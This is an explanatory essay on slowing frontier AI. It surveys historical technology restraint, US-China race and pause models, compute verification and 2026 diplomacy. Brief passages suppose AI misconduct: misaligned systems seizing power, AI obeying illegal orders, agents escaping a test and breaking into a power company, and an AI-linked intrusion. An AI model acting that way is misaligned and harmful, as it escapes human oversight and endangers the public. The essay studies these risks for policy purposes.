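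Faster progress can widen the gap in capability between companies even if their order never changes. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI research became five times as fast, that lead would equal fifteen months of progress at today's speed, which could decide who wins every contract, or a war. Slower progress would keep the gap smaller, so a slowdown might limit the leader's power while preserving its three-month lead.

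Releasing a model's weights does little about this problem, because it gives others the finished model but not the compute to run millions of copies or train the next one. Companies can also keep other models for themselves. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in a 2025 report that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, especially if no one else had access to the most capable systems. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might follow illegal orders that people could refuse.

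A joint slowdown by the leading companies would not remove that danger either, because its members could limit what they release while continuing to use better models internally. Whether the frontier is moving quickly or slowly, outsiders would need to know who has access to the most capable systems and what they use them for. The problem is therefore as much about oversight as about speed, and it bears on both bad outcomes Harris described, chaos and dystopia.

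### Companies, regulators, legislatures and the public

Companies are best placed to stop in an emergency because they know the most about their own models and can act fastest. Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait without asking anybody. But companies gain directly from going faster, and the public cannot vote them out, so they are badly placed to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

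A regulator can compare several companies' secrets without passing them on, and can change a rule as the evidence changes. But it needs staff who understand frontier models, and a government usually pays far less than the $400,000 or so that Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. A president who dislikes a rule may also appoint people who will not enforce it.

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk a society should take in exchange for faster cures or growth, because voters can remove its members. It can also bind every company in the country at once, which no single company can do. But it is slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. A legislature can partly overcome this by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and leaving the tests and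 thresholds to a regulator that must report back to it.

The public bears the risk but cannot easily judge a model. Polls can still show what people want from those who can judge one. Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute have all asked American adults about the trade-off between speed and safety.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024, 5,410 adults | Whether they worry more that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
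| Gallup, April and May 2025, 3,128 adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | Keep the rules 80%, as fast as possible 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | How developers should proceed with superintelligence | Not until it is safe and controllable 64%, current unregulated development 5% |

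The results agree in direction, although the institute campaigns for restraint and chose its own question. Gallup's wording probably raised support for rules because it combined safety with data security, so someone who cares only about privacy would have chosen the same answer. None of the questions included a drawback of restraint, such as a treatment arriving two years later. All three polls predate the Hugging Face incident and the appeals of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

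The polls don't clearly show whom Americans want in charge. In the same Pew survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Many Americans evidently distrust both. Amodei has likewise written that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. People who distrust both have a reason to divide the decision, so that a company can always choose to stop, a regulator can order it to, and neither can abolish a limit the legislature has set.

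## Have dangerous technologies been held back before?

Governments and scientists have held back things they knew how to do, sometimes for decades, but most of these efforts had advantages that AI lacks, and some of them failed. This history matters because a legal limit on AI would achieve little if nothing can stop a technological race. Many people believe that nothing can, because somebody will eventually build any technology that offers a large enough advantage. Harris disputed this in his TED talk by pointing to nuclear testing, the ozone layer and the editing of human embryos.

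### How common is restraint?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and he describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. Restraint can also be a mistake. For about thirty years, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year.

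Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that states built far better than the ones they didn't. But Maas's list of 160 cases can make restraint look more common than it is, since some of the technologies on it were not very good. For example, Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries seem a likelier reason. The list also cannot show how often restraint works, because there is no matching list of cases where it failed.

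States have pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Maas's count, and abandoned most of them. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. This is strong evidence that states don't always build whatever would make them more powerful, although many of the states that abandoned programmes had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

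The countries that most wanted nuclear weapons still raced. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic weapons under international control but let the United States keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some writers on AI conclude from this that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead, and both countries had tested hydrogen devices by August 1953.

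The closest precedent for restricting software is also discouraging. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, which held back its private development and use until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The rules slowed law-abiding companies but did little to stop people from copying encryption software. The encryption program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad.

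### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

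In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used genes from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

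About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), said that most work could resume if each laboratory's precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments had to wait, including those with the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines. Some experiments required airlocks and showers, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

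Congress never turned these rules into law. The NIH could enforce them because it funded most of the research and could withhold the money. Compliance weakened once there was a product to sell. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

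The fears about recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be greatly exaggerated. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of them without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster, but it lasted only seven months and did little harm. The rules that followed may even have helped the biotechnology industry. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston made it easier for the industry to operate there.

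Unlike the 2023 letter on AI, the biologists' moratorium covered a short list of experiments, had a planned conference to decide when it would end, and was proposed by people who were giving up their own work. Berg doubted that the same approach would succeed in later disputes, partly because so many involved economic self-interest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the incentives to abandon a voluntary agreement on frontier AI are too strong.

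### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with nearly twice the expected force. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Public alarm grew as scientists found fallout all over the world, and in 1955 governments began to negotiate a ban on tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the next eight years arguing about inspections for a test ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but underground tests could look like earthquakes, so the American government wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* records that the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year and the United States no fewer than seven. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban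 Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union eventually dropped underground tests from their negotiations over a nuclear test ban. They then agreed in ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other without on-site inspections. They signed the treaty in August 1963, and it has held among them ever since. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

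The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. The two superpowers moved their tests underground, where testing became routine. The State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concluded that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". A limit on AI could fail in the same way if it covered only what outsiders can easily see, such as very large training runs, because companies might then put their effort into better algorithms.

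Underground testing still causes disputes. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to improve the detection of muffled underground explosions, a problem that the negotiators of the first test ban treaty set aside more than sixty years ago.

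### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that a state may accept larger cuts than its rival when it badly wants an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty checked the initial missile counts, watched crews burn the missiles or cut them in half, and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) reports that each side also kept up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check vehicles as they left. Soviet leaders called inspection a cover for spying in the early 1960s but accepted it under Mikhail Gorbachev, so a government that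 refuses inspectors today may later admit them.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains that, according to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test, but together they produced a banned weapon. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violating it too. The United States withdrew in 2019, also citing China, which had built many missiles of the banned type and was never covered by the treaty.

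The treaty worked for about two decades and then failed for reasons that also matter for AI. One party probably found a way around the definitions, and a growing power outside the treaty made it less attractive to its members.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and its officials thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and likely to help poorer countries more than their own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, came into force in 1975. It now has 188 member states but no system for checking that they comply.

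The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Around the time it signed, it began to expand its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

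Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons program, later said he had believed the Americans were also violating the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, and a government that suspects its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable achievement and note that no state is known to have attacked another with a biological agent since 1975. They do not mention the Soviet bioweapons programme. The convention may have strengthened the taboo against using such weapons even though it failed to stop a superpower from making them. A taboo on use alone would be less reassuring for an AI system that might escape its makers' control, because the system would be dangerous before anyone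 decided to use it as a weapon. Aguirre lists advanced bioweapons among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop, but they are a poor example because of the Soviet programme.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is the most successful of these agreements. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

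A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it came to support international limits. By then it expected to be able to sell substitutes, and limits that also bound its competitors would create a market for them. The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required all members to stop using them, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries gained little by refusing to join. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out almost all of the chemicals it covers.

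Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal plants, and emissions fell again. No comparable measurement would reveal the training of a forbidden AI model.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

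CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, made it practical to change human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists responded much as they had to recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, then a published call to hold back, then a large conference. The conference was held in Washington in December 2015, and its organisers said it would be "irresponsible" to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society.

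In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third edited child followed. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none raised a public alarm. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

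One scientist with modest resources broke the norm, but it has not collapsed, and no other birth of an edited baby has been confirmed. Grace finds this restraint striking because countries did not formally coordinate it and genetic improvement could make a country more competitive. But that advantage is still mostly theoretical. Parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, and a country would wait decades for any benefit. Commercial interest is growing, though. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing.

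The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants. They thought the first one was at least ten years away and asked researchers not to create it. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells.

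Holding back from making mirror bacteria is especially easy because no company depends on them and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without them. Still, the case shows that scientists can act on a danger before anyone has been hurt. No one knows yet whether they will keep holding back once they are close to being able to make a mirror cell.

### What helped, and how frontier AI compares

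The table gives a rough judgement of the conditions in each case.

| Case | Few producers | Visible harm | Good substitutes | Modest value | Workable checks | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Partly | At first | Partly | Yes, for seven months |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, underground tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, among those who signed |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | Disputed | No | No |
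| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes, other missiles | Yes | Yes, until 2001 | For about two decades |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo editing | No | Partly | Yes, embryo testing | So far | No | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Too early to say |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Little so far | Partly | No | Partly | |

No major power in these seven cases gave up something that it considered essential and could not replace. The superpowers kept testing bombs underground and kept their submarine missiles. Seven cases are too few to prove which condition matters most, and people who favour restraint are more likely to have heard of the successes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that arms control agreements are rare.

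The small number of producers is the feature of frontier AI most favourable to restraint. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and that most of those chips sit in large data centres. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Making biological weapons has never required anything as conspicuous or as hard to buy.

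This advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. A secret programme would still need skilled people, and Barnett thinks their disappearance might be noticed because so few researchers can advance the frontier. But the Soviet Union hid far more scientists for over fifteen years.

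Visible harm provides less motive for restraint in AI, which has had no equivalent of the *Lucky Dragon* or the ozone hole. The Hugging Face incident alarmed people in the industry, but it injured nobody, and most of the public has no reason to remember it. The biologists of 1974 acted without visible harm, but they gave up only a few months of work on a technique that had not yet earned any money.

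Today's models and narrow scientific tools could substitute for more powerful AI in some uses. They might satisfy many customers, but not a government that wants the strongest military or a company whose investors expect it to lead. In this respect frontier AI is more like the hydrogen bomb than CFCs. Maas says in his Verfassungsblog essay that states have found it easier to abandon technologies that take many years to develop and bring in no money along the way. AI companies, by contrast, earn billions of dollars from each generation of models while they work on the next.

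Restraint is also hard to restore with software once somebody has broken it. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it burn. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a small portable drive, and Barnett writes that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of stopping the training of a dangerous model than of removing the model afterwards.

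How much these weaknesses matter depends on the danger. Fallout fell sharply even though France and China kept testing, and embryo editing stayed rare even though one man did it. Each violation did limited harm. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that stopped all but one developer might fail completely. A ban that missed a few developers would still be useful against cyberattacks or rapid job losses.

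Restraint can also be worthwhile even if it is temporary. The nuclear powers stopped testing from November 1958 to September 1961, before any treaty and without inspectors. That is longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The Soviet Union then broke the moratorium with two days' notice, and the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. An AI pause could end just as abruptly, with companies holding far more chips than when it began, so governments would need to use the time to agree on what comes next.

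## Could the United States and China hold back together?

A lasting limit on frontier AI would need the support of at least the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Many people who otherwise accept the case for restraint fear that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government would end up with the most powerful technology ever made. Chinese officials have a similar reason to fear the United States, which is ahead.

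### The case for staying ahead

Suppose a government controls AI systems that match the best people at every kind of mental work, which are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). It could run millions of copies as scientists, engineers and military planners. These would improve its economy, weapons and AI, so a small lead could soon become a large one. The country might eventually have what Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. A government that no longer needed human soldiers or officials would be very hard to overthrow, so the countries it dominated might never regain their independence. On this view, a country that holds back relies on its rival's goodwill to stay independent.

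Amodei accepts much of this argument. In his November essay, he describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The argument is strongest against a long halt by one country. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and during a halt they would have nothing new to copy. The United States could therefore pause briefly without losing its lead. Racing may also gain the United States less than it expects, because American companies cannot yet keep out foreign intelligence services, and China could steal a powerful model soon after its developer finished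 it.

Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a better model would lead to military domination. He asks how large a lead would have to be, how long it would have to last, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. Advanced AI might improve all of these, but power stations and weapons factories take time to build.

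### Is racing in a country's own interest?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even a purely selfish government should not race. They make claims about the dangers of a race, the value of winning it, and how a rival would respond to restraint.

A race would endanger the winner as well as the loser. Misaligned systems might seize power, or someone might misuse systems that obey. A country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Repeated shocks from AI might cause societies to collapse, or competition might lead people to hand over control to AI little by little. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Reducing the others requires laws, treaties and political trust, which take time to build however fast AI improves.

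A race could also upset nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a country find its rival's missile submarines, the rival could no longer count on retaliating, and might put its weapons on hair-trigger alert. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if the country refuses to stop development, and doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models.

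Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need a lead of many AI generations, not just one, to dominate the others. Rivals could prevent this by stealing the leader's models or attacking its data centres. If AI improved itself very rapidly, the leader might get far enough ahead, but it would also be more likely that no government controlled the AI.

Finally, they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's restraint makes its rival substantially less likely to race. A country that races may convince its rival that it must race too.

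They illustrate the argument with payoffs, starting with the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies also face. The table shows one country's payoff as each consideration is added.

| Outcome | At the start | After counting the dangers | After doubting dominance | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
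| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers and the doubts about dominance are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third column of payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the rise from 3 to 5 in the value of joint restraint changes this. With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. If joint restraint were worth 3.5, that chance would have to be more than two in three. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so neither threshold is an estimate, but the comparison shows how much the choice depends on trust.

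The claim about influencing the rival is therefore the most important of the three and the weakest. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited modest government spending, the movement of researchers between countries, and the publication of many models' weights as signs that no race to AGI was under way. That evidence suggests China had not yet chosen to race, but it doesn't show that American restraint would keep it from doing so. In one discouraging precedent, the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

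Their case about the dangers is much stronger. If a race were likely enough to kill everyone, a country could be better off holding back even if its rival raced. They mention this possibility but leave it out of their payoffs. For a government that thinks the danger is lower, their argument is a good reason to seek an agreement but a weak reason to stop alone for long.

### How long could an agreement last?

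In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Suppose δ is 0.132 and copying at first produces 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research. The follower then needs ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, to close a six-month gap. It takes longer than six months because there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer.

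A leader can therefore hold back alone for a while, but it becomes more exposed every month. In the scenario, the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both countries do. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months to avoid losing its lead, but a joint pause can continue, reducing the probability to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

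These low figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff period, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% in a race.

Some domestic rules could backfire if the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Requiring researchers to use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up by building very dangerous systems of its own. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout, and devoting 25% to safety, lowers the probability to 41%. This is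 a reason to prefer limits on compute if the United States acts alone, although the AI Futures Project's risk limit might work well in a joint agreement.

For an agreement to last, each country must be able to respond in time if the other cheats. Gan gives both governments the same invented payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 3.2 for cheating successfully
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

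If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both countries get 1.0, the payoff from a race. If the chance of this is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. A higher chance makes cheating worth less than keeping the agreement, so monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat.

But factories keep making chips during the pause. In the model, each country's compute doubles every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to overtake the paused leader. Monitors then have less time to find it, and faster monitoring costs more.

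| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the agreement is worth less than a race, which has a value of 1.0, so neither country would choose to continue it. The visible gap between the countries has not changed by then. The agreement would fail even if both had kept every promise, because of what each might do next.

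How long the agreement would hold depends heavily on the assumptions. It would hold for almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after catching the other cheating, the agreement's duration would fall to about 11 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend it to about 25 months, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more.

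The invented payoffs also assume milder dangers than the rest of the scenario does. With the scenario's own figures, a race at first looks so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Under those figures, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. The model also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, although the leader in the scenario would still finish first after restarting.

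Gan's general point, that a pause that lets chips pile up becomes harder to enforce, does not depend on the exact date. A long agreement therefore needs monitoring that improves over time, or a limit on new chips as well as on training.

### What could inspectors check?

Large training runs leave physical traces. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 100 to 200 megawatts, including cooling, as much as a small city. It needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Power use indicates how much computing a site is doing, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

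| What to check | Possible methods | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory records, declarations and counts on site | Smuggled chips and undeclared stocks |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power supply and visits | Training spread over many small sites |
| What the chips are doing | Logs, auditors and devices that monitor network traffic | Training that resembles ordinary use |
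| New algorithms | Published research, interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas that researchers keep secret |

Training usually needs far more communication between chips than serving customers does, so a device on the network could help tell them apart. The AI Futures Project also suggests altering data centres so that their chips can run existing models but not train new ones. This may not be enough, because companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and collecting the results, which looks a lot like normal use.

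A state's compliance is harder to check than a company's. Software that reports what a chip is doing may be enough if nobody opens the machine, but a government can tamper with its own hardware. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop monitoring hardware before any agreement. If an agreement came before that hardware was ready, each country might need to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

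Secret research on better algorithms is the most serious gap, because a small group can test many ideas on few chips. A compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, but inspectors would have to guess how much this research had achieved.

Inspection can also endanger the country being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance often exposes a country's military weaknesses. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how to copy a model or attack the building. Gan's model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not this loss of security, so both countries might give up on an agreement earlier than the model suggests.

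### Plan A and threatened sabotage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a full agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI develop under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only at audited sites. All AI research is public, which makes cheating easier to notice and gives companies less reason to pursue capability in secret.

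The project expects an agreement like this to gain years, possibly decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. But a long pause would also create a large overhang of unused compute, which the project calls "dry tinder". It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could count on keeping its chips if the agreement broke down. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or tight control of new chips.

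Countries might also restrain each other without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state threatens to disable any rival project that seeks superintelligence. A state would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government believed the threat, none would begin such a project.

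Threatening to sabotage a rival's project requires neither trust nor inspectors inside the rival's buildings. However, a government still has to know which data centre to attack, so a hidden project would weaken deterrence just as it would weaken a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better cybersecurity could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A mistaken report about one training run might then start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage also does little to stop progress in algorithms, so any delay would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but they consider cooperation safer.

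### The diplomacy of late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

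China's official account is brief. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The text describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and contains no promise to slow down, share tests or admit inspectors. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua's list calls it AI.

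A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even without any limits. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But Berkowitz notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models, so an American official might have nothing to report until well into the crisis.

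Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included this in its written statements. Even if both governments honoured it, the agreement would restrict how armies use AI without limiting the capability of the systems companies build.

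Other governments and the United Nations have started wider efforts.

| Initiative | Who is involved | What it asks for | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks about risks and benefits, and messages about incidents | No |
| November talks | United States and China | Human control and unspecified guardrails | No |
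| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No |
| UN Secretary-General's request, 23 November | All countries | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Britain, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Not as proposed |

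The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, which has no deadlines or common risk limits. António Guterres's request to the UN's members could lead to a limit, but he cannot impose one. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Taken literally, this principle might require a ban on fully automated AI research, but his proposal does not yet include one.

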